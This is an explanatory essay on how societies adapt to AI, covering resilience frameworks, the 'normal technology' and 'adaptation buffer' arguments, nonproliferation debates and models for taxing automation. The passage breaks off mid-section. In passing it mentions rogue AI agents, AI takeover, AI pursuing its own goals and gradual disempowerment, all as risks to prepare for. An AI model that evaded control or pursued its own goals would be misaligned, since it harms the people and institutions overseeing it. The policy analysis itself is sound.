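# Societal adaptability to AI: how institutions, workers and norms adjust, and what depends on it

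## What it means for a society to adapt to AI

Societal adaptability to artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's capacity to adjust its institutions, workforce and norms to the changes that AI brings. Many researchers and governments call this capacity "resilience", a word with roots in ecology and disaster planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) uses the word for the ability of a society's systems to withstand shocks, recover from them and adapt. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of international research priorities, lists societal resilience as one of its four areas, alongside assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling AI. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also argued for a whole-society approach to resilience in October 2026, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences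 against growing AI risks* (2026).

A single change can require a lot of adjustment. Suppose that within four years AI systems come to do most of what payroll clerks do. The clerks have to find other work, and some have to learn a new trade while living on less than they used to earn. Colleges that teach payroll and bookkeeping have to close those courses, rewrite them, or keep them for the few people who will check the software's results. Benefit offices get many claims from people whose old jobs are not coming back, and schemes designed to support people between similar jobs do little for them. Legislators may have to extend benefits, fund retraining, and decide who is liable when the software gets someone's wages wrong.

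Students, employers and governments have to act without knowing when AI will be able to do a particular job. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) cites AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals stop training radiologists, which looks premature a decade later. Students will not spend years and tuition fees on a skill that seems about to lose its value, and if employers and governments stop training people too early, there may be too few workers to do the job before AI can take it over. States faced a similar shortage at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when 24 million American workers lost their jobs. States had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going, because the systems ran on COBOL, a language from before the internet that introductory courses rarely teach.

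People who write about adaptability have different outcomes in mind, which are easily confused. Some want a smooth transition to an economy with advanced AI, without long spells of lost income, mass unrest or institutional breakdown. Others worry about catastrophe, meaning harm that kills very large numbers of people or permanently damages civilisation, such as an epidemic engineered with AI's help. A third concern is lock-in, in which a state of affairs, perhaps a set of values or a ruling group, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. A country could find every displaced worker a new job and still suffer such an epidemic. It could also avoid both mass unemployment and an epidemic but end up under a government that nobody can remove.

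Still, a rough transition might feed a larger disaster. *Infinite Potential* reports on seven scenario games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acting as US policymakers faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI job losses and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's recommendations afterwards included retraining and community resilience, which it treated as matters of national security. Because RAND wrote the scenario, the games aren't evidence of how likely such a sequence is, but they do suggest that the existing tools for dealing with it are weak.

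### Adapting to a capability that already exists

The account on which later work builds comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They separate two ways of dealing with a dangerous AI capability. A capability-modifying intervention changes which capabilities developers create or who can use them: a company trains its model to refuse certain requests, for instance, or releases it in stages. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and adjusts the rest of society so that less harm follows. (Adaptation can also mean seizing the benefits of a technology, but Bernardi and colleagues deal only with the harms.)

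Climate policy has the same division. Mitigation cuts emissions to reduce warming, while adaptation limits the damage from the warming that still occurs. Bernardi's companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives flood defences and a change of crops as examples of adaptation. Countries pay for both mitigation and adaptation, and the paper cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The paper rejects in advance any reading of its argument as a call to go easy on AI developers. It also concedes that the comparison with climate is imperfect, because AI moves faster and the path from an AI system to a harm is often far less direct than the path from carbon dioxide to a flood.

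Dangerous AI capabilities are hard to keep out of circulation because of diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to many users. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, but the cost of matching that model's performance later falls. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing costs. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to a count that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required.

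Open-weight models spread even faster. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. A small team can remove the safeguards cheaply. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of the international safety report, identifies these models as the ones whose misuse is hardest to prevent and trace. Restrictions also have a drawback even when they work, because a model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

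Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages to find where a society can intervene. The stages are development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages written for a particular recipient. A company develops a general-purpose model that writes convincing email. The model diffuses, and a cybercriminal gets access to it. He uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when somebody falls for a message and he gets into confidential files. The impact comes later, when he sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

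People can intervene at each link in this chain. During development, the company can make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. To limit diffusion, it can keep the model on its own servers and cut off customers who break its terms. Adaptation starts where these capability-modifying measures have failed or where nobody has tried them.

Avoidance measures make the harmful act harder or less attractive before anyone attempts it. Firms can hide the names and contact details of their staff, and the state can credibly threaten punishment. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it follows the crime, because the prospect of it deters people. Defence measures try to stop the emails from succeeding once they arrive. The manufacturer trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspicious messages, and lets very few people open the sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.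 Remedies limit the harm if the thief gets in. The manufacturer can plant false documents among the real ones in advance, and the government can make it less tempting for engineers to work for the foreign buyer, who may be unable to use the documents without their know-how. In the companion essay, the criminal is after money instead, so the defence is spam filters and the remedy is insurance or compensation.

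Bernardi and colleagues work through two more misuse cases, election manipulation and attacks on infrastructure, and one in which institutions gradually hand decisions to AI. They do not work through job loss, but the chain applies fairly easily to the payroll clerks. The use is the employer's purchase of the software, the initial harm is the dismissal, and the impact is the lost income and its consequences. A tax on replacing staff would count as avoidance, a transfer to another department as defence, and retraining or income support as remedy. Bernardi and colleagues remark in a footnote that compensation could in principle exceed the old wage, which would leave the person better off, at least financially. The vocabulary of threat fits less well because the software, unlike a phishing email, benefits the employer and its customers, and a measure that blocks its use would take those benefits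 away.

All this has to happen repeatedly. The paper describes a three-step cycle in which a society identifies and assesses the risks, identifies and assesses possible responses, then implements the best of them and measures whether they work. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. The first step requires early information, such as tests of models before release and reports of incidents afterwards. With enough warning, a society can act before the harm occurs. For example, when AI tools for finding software flaws were on the way, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure against them.

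Road safety is an example of this cycle. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970, then fell even as the number of vehicles kept rising, according to the essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags account for part of the fall, and speed limits, safety campaigns and a new intolerance of drink-driving for some of the rest. This is encouraging, but the adaptation was slow. The response to smoking was slow too, with decades passing between wide knowledge of the danger and measures to reduce it. Bernardi and colleagues list the usual obstacles to adaptation: the people who must act do not share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack the money or skill, and countries fail to coordinate. They add that delay in adapting to AI can itself do harm, because some damage is hard to undo. In the labour market, for example, they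 argue that adjusting in the early stages of automation is easier than repairing a society after mass discontent has set in.

None of this is evidence that adaptation works. The paper offers a way to generate options, and it explicitly makes no claim for the merits of any particular measure in its examples.

### Surviving a shock and changing the system

Disaster research divides resilience into several capacities, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies that division to AI. Coping capacity is the means to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover immediately afterward. Adaptive capacity consists of the policies and means to adjust over the medium and long term. Some scholars add transformative capacity, the ability to change a system fundamentally, which may involve replacing its institutions.

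On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, so that attackers could not exploit the flaws, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, while the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws. Shutting down websites is the crudest form of coping, because it protects the data by withdrawing the service. The British Budget that followed also funded slower work. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, which mostly builds adaptive capacity, and £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents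 with rogue AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

These capacities can conflict. Coping, as Gandhi and colleagues explain, usually means preserving a system's structure and returning to normal, while adaptation and transformation may require giving up what was normal. The return of the COBOL programmers, for example, kept the payments flowing but also prolonged the use of a system that the states had failed to modernise. RAND now proposes a standing reserve of human workers for critical sectors in case AI systems fail or are hacked, with paid training places, bonuses for experienced staff and regular drills. This seems a sensible precaution for an electricity grid, but doing the same for payroll clerks would use public money to keep people in a shrinking trade. Before a society can judge how resilient it is, it has to decide which of its parts it would want back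 after a shock.

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) defines resilience as restoring effective functioning while preserving core purposes and values. By that definition, a society can lose the payroll office and still be resilient, as long as people are still paid correctly and can challenge mistakes. The definition is useful only where people agree on the purposes.

### How to measure adaptability

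Gandhi and colleagues built the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to fill a gap in how companies judge new models. Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, but the harm it does will also depend on the country it affects. A model that can help with hacking is a bigger problem for a country with few security specialists and a lot of unpatched software. The framework therefore describes the country, using three pillars: vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely or worse), coping capacity, and adaptive capacity, which includes transformative measures. Nobody can observe any of these directly, so the framework uses a set of measurable indicators as proxies for each.

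For a trial run the team filled in the framework for Australia from public data. Some of the entries, with percentage scores from the Global Health Security Index, were these:

| Pillar | Cyber attack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff had cyber incidents (OECD average 19.53%) | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6) |
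| Coping capacity | 1.8 million software developers on the GitHub platform, 19th in the world; a round-the-clock national response centre | 100% for real-time disease surveillance; 61.1% for health supply chains |
| Adaptive capacity | Top tier of an international cybersecurity index; 15% of government entities met required security practices in 2024 | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA before sale |

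The entries are hard to interpret. Gandhi and colleagues use GitHub accounts as a proxy for cybersecurity professionals, though most people who share code do not work in cybersecurity. Australia is a model for the world on one measure of adaptive capacity, but on the other, roughly six in seven of its government entities fall short of the country's own rules. Gandhi and colleagues did not try to combine the entries into a score, and they say the main obstacle is that the framework has no baseline. They had neither defined how much resilience is enough nor gathered the same data for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's level is adequate. They concluded only that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening and training for chemical and biological incidents, its government's security habits and its cyber workforce.

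A wider gap is that the trial covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so a country where half the clerks had lost their jobs could score well on almost every measure. Gandhi and colleagues present these threats as an illustration and suggest adding others, including over-reliance on AI, emotional dependence and the loss of skills. Labour economics has measures of how workers would fare, including an index of their means to get through a job change, but these are not part of the framework.

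New public spending also clearly favours security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £165 million for protection against biological threats and £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry. Job centres and colleges have their own budgets, so these figures overstate the overall imbalance.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026) extends the framework from countries to companies. Gandhi and colleagues treat society as the setting in which a company releases its product, whereas Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) examine how the company's decisions affect that setting. They keep the three pillars but focus on the risk from AI agents, and they replace measures such as hospital beds and stockpiles with 16 indicators of company conduct. The vulnerability indicators cover how widely a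 company's agents have spread and how much those agents may do without approval. Coping capacity includes the means to halt an agent and repair the damage, and adaptive capacity includes outside testing and public reporting of incidents.

Simons and colleagues tested their method on Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and sorting the 142 relevant passages by indicator. Coverage was good where resilience also helps sales, as with security products and checks on an agent's identity. It was thin on fixed limits on deployment, emergency shutdown, and redress for people whom an agent has harmed, where a promise could disadvantage the company. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures only what Microsoft discloses, so it can miss undocumented safeguards and count documented ones that don't exist. One company also can't represent the whole industry.

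They also warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword. Technology companies use the term in their philanthropy and in their arguments against regulation. Talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave the adjusting to everyone it affects, such as the payroll clerks.

### What adaptability depends on

Discussions of whether a society will adapt to AI often raise three factors. Institutional flexibility is the ability of legislatures, agencies, courts and firms to change their rules and routines in time. Retraining and income support determine whether people who lose work can move to other work without financial ruin. Norms are the shared expectations about when to trust an AI system, what pupils should do for themselves and which decisions a person must make. Attitudes to drink-driving show that norms can change a lot over time. The record so far is short, and the *International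 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

Much of the disagreement is about time. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* describes an "adaptation-speed problem": AI systems can enter a workplace faster than the organisation can change how it runs the work. Some writers conclude that governments or companies must slow AI to a pace that societies can absorb. Others think speed is only part of the danger, because a society may adjust successfully by handing work and decisions to AI, and its people may lose their influence in the process, which is known as gradual disempowerment. More optimistic writers answer that adoption is slow enough for societies to prepare, and some of them count on an adaptation buffer, the time between when people foresee that a dangerous capability will become widely available and when it does.

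## The view that adoption takes long enough for societies to prepare

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to transform economies over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adjust. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues more narrowly that societies usually get some warning before a dangerous capability reaches everyone, and that they can use the time to build defences. One can accept either claim without the other.

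Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control and that it will spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

### Why the effects might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods, applications and adoption, which people often confuse when they talk about AI progress. Methods are the underlying techniques and what they make possible. Applications are the products companies build with them, and adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. In an example from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are the method and a code editor with built-in AI is the application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and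 much later people may come to expect software tailored to each user.

Before a model that can calculate wages correctly could change the payroll clerks' work, somebody would have to turn it into a product that handles tax codes, pensions and back pay. Each employer would then have to connect the product to its records, check it against the old system and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Products take a long time to develop when they have to learn from the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because safety limited how far companies could expand each round. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so developers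 may have to repeat the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The failure of a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic helps explain the caution. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

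People who hold this view cite electrification as their main historical precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electricity alone did not make their plants much more efficient. The gains came when they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

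For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, while much of a lawyer's work requires judgements that are hard to grade. They are also wary of counting users, because the 40% of American adults who used generative AI in August 2024 used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

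Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to other tasks as AI makes some cheap, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. But they also foresee heavy job losses in some occupations, and recall the harsh conditions of the Industrial Revolution. They want stronger safety nets and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

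Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that AI may soon accelerate its own development. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their argument is about deployment and would hold however fast AI methods improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood their view.

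That is a good answer to anyone who expects a better model to transform the economy overnight, but it is less convincing if AI can shorten the later stages too. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, whereas an AI system can write some of the software that connects it to an employer's records. History alone can't settle how much time this will save, and Narayanan and Kapoor name the adoption rate of new applications as a number to keep watching. They present their forecast as the median outcome, without probabilities, and leave out military AI.

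### Resilience instead of drastic intervention

Slow adoption by firms does not protect people from criminals, who can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. Their confidence about misuse therefore rests on a separate argument, that defenders can keep up if societies invest in resilience.

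Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many measures to build resilience that should help whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring reports of AI incidents and building early-warning systems. They are more cautious about open models, competition between developers and having several regulators rather than one. These would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue these measures for now, while preparing to change course.

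They prefer this to drastic restrictions for two reasons. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

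Thompson had accepted their account of the labour market. He argued, though, that AI has dangers that even its developers cannot foresee, and that these justify extraordinary action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan give three criteria for what counts as extraordinary:

- The government restricts an activity because of harms it anticipates, without evidence that they have occurred.
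- The restrictions fall on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a stranger might misuse.
- The government bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by declaring an emergency or issuing an executive order.

The more of the three criteria an intervention meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and call export controls on chips modest. They object most to licensing that would let a government decide which models anyone may release.

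Their evidence about how much effort restrictions take is mostly historical. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the need for enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, made it easier. The core techniques for building AI are well known, so any restrictions would constantly erode. Governments would have to keep adding more, on open-weight models, on paid access to capable models and perhaps on the movement of researchers. They would have to make the same effort for the next powerful technology.

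Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the US government tried to restrict encryption by imposing export controls, proposing compulsory backdoors and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its history is a weak precedent for software that could help a novice make a pathogen.

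Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer parallel. They have long searched at a scale no human can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders eventually benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that, for a time on the early internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

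Governments have so far invested little in resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to weak state capacity. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, but resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies, firms and local bodies to work together. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case, because a defence that depends on competent everyday government may not arrive in a country they describe as bad at governing.

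### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that somebody will try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. She rejects the conclusion others draw from these premises, that the only answer is to keep such AI permanently out of most people's hands.

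Toner's reason is that a fixed capability gets cheaper after somebody first reaches it. The first developer needs some of the largest computing clusters of its day and has to find out what works. Others then learn that it can be done, and often how. Better algorithms get the same performance from less computation, and hardware gets cheaper. Once a developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, users pay only to run it. She writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster often runs on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

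Suppose a capability costs $100 million when a company first reaches it, and the cost then falls as fast as Mosaic claimed for GPT-3, to a tenth in two years. After four years it would cost $1 million, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. The trend is easy to miss because the cost of training the best model keeps rising.

A government that wants to know who is building the most powerful systems can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Toner calls this a frontier target. Stopping novices from getting help making smallpox is a fixed-capability target, and the number of people to watch grows every year. She compares this second problem to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains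 traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Many supporters of open-source AI end their argument here, but Toner objects that the danger remains. She proposes instead to build defences during the adaptation buffer, the period between the forecast of a capability and its wide availability.

Suppose that in January 2027 tests show that AI will soon be able to guide a novice into a water company's control systems. In June a leading developer's private model can do it, and by March 2028 anyone can download a model that can. Helen Toner's essay measures the buffer from the forecast, which would give the water company 14 months to prepare, including five before the capability exists. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host measures it from a developer's first demonstration of the capability, which would leave nine months.

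Earlier forecasts and later releases would both lengthen the buffer. If researchers had foreseen the capability in October 2026, the water company would have had 17 months. One way to get earlier warning is to run trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. If developers had held back open versions until September 2028, the company would have had 20 months from the January forecast, or 23 months with both changes. Toner supports such delays, including keeping the newest models private for a while. When she wrote, she thought one buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

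She suggests ways to use the time, while stressing that she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. For cyber attacks, governments could teach infrastructure operators what is coming and help them rework their security. They could also reward companies for putting the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers get equivalent ones, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests:

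- screening orders for synthetic DNA and access to other key materials
- developing treatments and vaccines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and the means to scale up production quickly
- stockpiling protective equipment
- expanding the monitoring of disease.

Many of these measures need no AI at all, so a society can start on them before it has access to the newest models.

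### The dispute over nonproliferation

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a technology with both civilian and military uses should spread freely if it favours defenders, but that governments should restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI often favours attackers in biology and critical infrastructure.

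A new pathogen can spread much faster than scientists can develop a cure, and many viruses still have none. Infrastructure has what Hendrycks and colleagues call "patch lag". Operators leave flaws in their software for years or even decades, because the system cannot stop running or because the company that wrote the software has closed. The defender has to fix every flaw because an attacker needs to find only one. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They expect a similar group could do far more harm with AI's help.

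Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, on model weights and on public access to models. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, inspect data centres and have chips report their location, so that a smuggled chip could shut itself down. Developers would protect the weights of their models from terrorists and disloyal employees. Models open to the public would refuse dangerous requests, though verified users such as virologists could get fuller access. Countries would also agree never to release the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills, since nobody can recall weights after publication. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that chip controls would not stop all smuggling, and they consider it implausible to keep a superpower from stealing weights.

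Toner thinks several of these tools could work on frontier targets. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement. Similarly, a ban on releasing expert virologist models can work while few developers are able to train one, but falling costs will let others who never agreed to the ban do so too.

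She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two, and that they fear an AI takeover at least as much as terrorism. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, which makes them seem to be asking for permanent and invasive controls they don't want. But she notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do appear to want indefinite restrictions.

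Those who favour a longer buffer can argue that any ban on a fixed capability will eventually fail if costs keep falling. Those who favour bans can respond that a longer buffer may achieve little if attackers have a lasting advantage, because there may be no adequate defence to build. The PHP shutdown of October 2026 partly supports both sides, because AI gave defenders warning of the flaws but they still had to take websites offline.

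Toner's argument seems stronger over the long run, because societies can reduce the attackers' advantage. A water company can patch its systems faster by spending more on maintenance. Screening DNA orders can stop an attack even when no cure exists, and protective masks work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Hendrycks and colleagues' controls are still useful because they give societies time to take these measures.

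### Ordinary adjustment or urgent projects

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances very fast, a society could face several new threats at once, along with economic disruption and an international crisis, and she is pessimistic about its chances. Even a single threat could arrive too quickly, for example if somebody discovered a technique that makes publicly available models much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to respond. Infrastructure operators might also be unable to overhaul their security. She excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have long experience of dealing with criminals who use new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

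Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about most of this. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals as speculative, and expect defences against misuse to help against it too. They argue that organisations would not hand important decisions to a system before it had proved reliable in less important ones. They accept that bioterrorism is a real risk but see it as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online.

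By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had moved closer to Toner on misuse. They write that if restrictions can gain only a few months, investing in resilience should be the urgent priority. They still want governments to build resilience by improving normal policymaking, which would also help with later technologies. Toner wants several large, ambitious projects for each threat, starting immediately. In the 14-month example, a government that waited for its next annual budget might release money for water security ten months in, leaving engineers four months to find and fix the flaws before anyone could download the model.

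## The view that AI must be slowed to a pace societies can absorb

If institutions cannot adjust any faster, governments could try to slow the change. Some economists would slow workplace automation so that fewer people lose their jobs at once. Many researchers and executives at AI companies want the means to slow the development of new models, mainly so that safety work can catch up. Evidence for one policy does not always support the other.

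### Why speed matters when the number of lost jobs stays the same

The share of workers who are between jobs equals the share displaced each year multiplied by the number of years each person needs to resettle. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI displaces 10% of a country's workers over 20 years, or 0.5% a year. If each person needs two years to resettle, 1% of the workforce is between jobs at any time. If the same displacement takes four years, the share rises to 5%.

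| 10% of workers displaced | Two years to resettle | One year to resettle |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 years | 1% | 0.5% |
| Over four years | 5% | 2.5% |

If people needed half as long to resettle, both figures would halve. In the four-year case, that would relieve job centres as much as spreading the displacement over eight years.

On these assumptions a slower pace doesn't reduce the total hardship. Each displaced payroll clerk still loses two years, but fewer need help at the same time. But resettling takes longer when many people search at once, because they compete for the same vacancies and training places. If the average rose to three years in the four-year case, 7.5% of the workforce would be unsettled instead of 5%. A slow decline also lets some clerks reach retirement in their old job, while school-leavers choose another trade.

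### The economic case for slowing adoption

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask whether a government should slow down a technology that will eventually make everyone better off. In their model, workers start with equal wages in many separate jobs. A new technology then becomes able to do some of those jobs, at a cost that keeps falling. Only a fixed fraction of the affected workers manage to move to other jobs each year. The rest can't earn more than the technology costs, because employers would use the technology instead. Wages in the other jobs rise.

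Suppose software can do a payroll clerk's work for £20,000 a year. The clerk then can't earn more than that. A 10% tax on the software raises the limit to £22,000. Firms use less software, so the country produces less, but the loss from a small tax is tiny because it deters only the uses that were barely profitable. The benefit goes to people whose income has just fallen, and the government can also share out the revenue.

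In the basic version of the model, the best tax rate is a sum over all groups of workers. For each group, Lehr and Restrepo multiply three quantities:

- the group's total wages, divided by spending on the technology
- the proportion by which an extra pound is worth more to that group than to the average person
- the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%.

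The tax falls to zero in the long run, because nobody is left in the affected jobs to protect. If supporting wages makes workers less eager to leave those jobs, the tax should fall sooner.

Lehr and Restrepo then apply the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States. They estimate that only 2.7% of the affected workers moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, half would still not have moved after about 26 years, though they would be working for lower pay rather than unemployed. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and recovered only by 2025. The best policy would have been a tax of 7.5% to 10% on the technology from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the version with the quickest phase-out. The tax would have turned a welfare loss of 1% to 3% for these workers into a gain of up to 1%.

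The right pace depends heavily on how easily workers can change jobs. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990, exposing workers in protected industries to foreign competition. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years later. The sudden cut would have made sense only if 20% of the affected workers could change jobs each year, but the estimated share was 3%.

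None of this supports slower AI research. A tax can protect the same wages as slower invention would, but it also raises money and leaves the better technology available. With the best tax in place, faster technical progress always increases welfare in the model, because a government can use the tax to reproduce the slower path. Lehr and Restrepo found no overall gain from slower progress in automation even without a tax.

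The tax is also a second-best policy. If the government could identify displaced workers and pay them directly, there would be no reason to tax the technology. But officials struggle to tell whether someone lost a job to a machine or for some other reason. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that a US programme for workers displaced by trade paid less than one extra cent for every dollar of income lost.

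Lehr and Restrepo's argument relies on helping people who have become worse off, but Beraja and Zorzi, whose work they discuss, make a case for a temporary tax even if the government doesn't care about equality. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, displaced workers wait for a chance to move and then go through a spell of unemployment or retraining. They lose income now and may earn more later, but they can't borrow enough against their later pay to get through the bad years, so a pound this year matters far more to them than a pound in ten years.

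Firms weigh current costs against future profits at the market interest rate, without taking into account that the workers they displace are short of money. As a result, they automate too early and displace too many people. A temporary tax on automation would slow it while workers move to other jobs. In Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 estimates, the best pace of automation was about half the pace firms would choose. Affordable loans for displaced workers would weaken this reason for the tax, but banks have little reason to lend to people who have just lost their salaries.

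In both models the only harm from the technology is lost income. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) adds the danger of misuse. In its model, many sectors can adopt a more productive technology whose risks society learns about over time. The best path of adoption is gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. Waiting to learn is most valuable when a mistake is hard to reverse, so it matters more before releasing a model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are public, than before replacing an employer's payroll software.

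Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption, even though it increases the benefits lost by delay. This holds if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. One explanation is that when growth is fast, most of the benefit and most of the possible damage are still to come. A society that waits to learn more gives up a relatively small early benefit and may avoid committing itself to something much more harmful.

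In this model, firms adopt AI too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage it causes. Applying one rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz describes the recommended policy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Under such a policy, a government could let payroll offices adopt AI sooner than power stations.

### A century of change in a decade

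A government can use these measures only if it can design, pass and adjust them in time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of change into a decade, and that institutions would not keep up.

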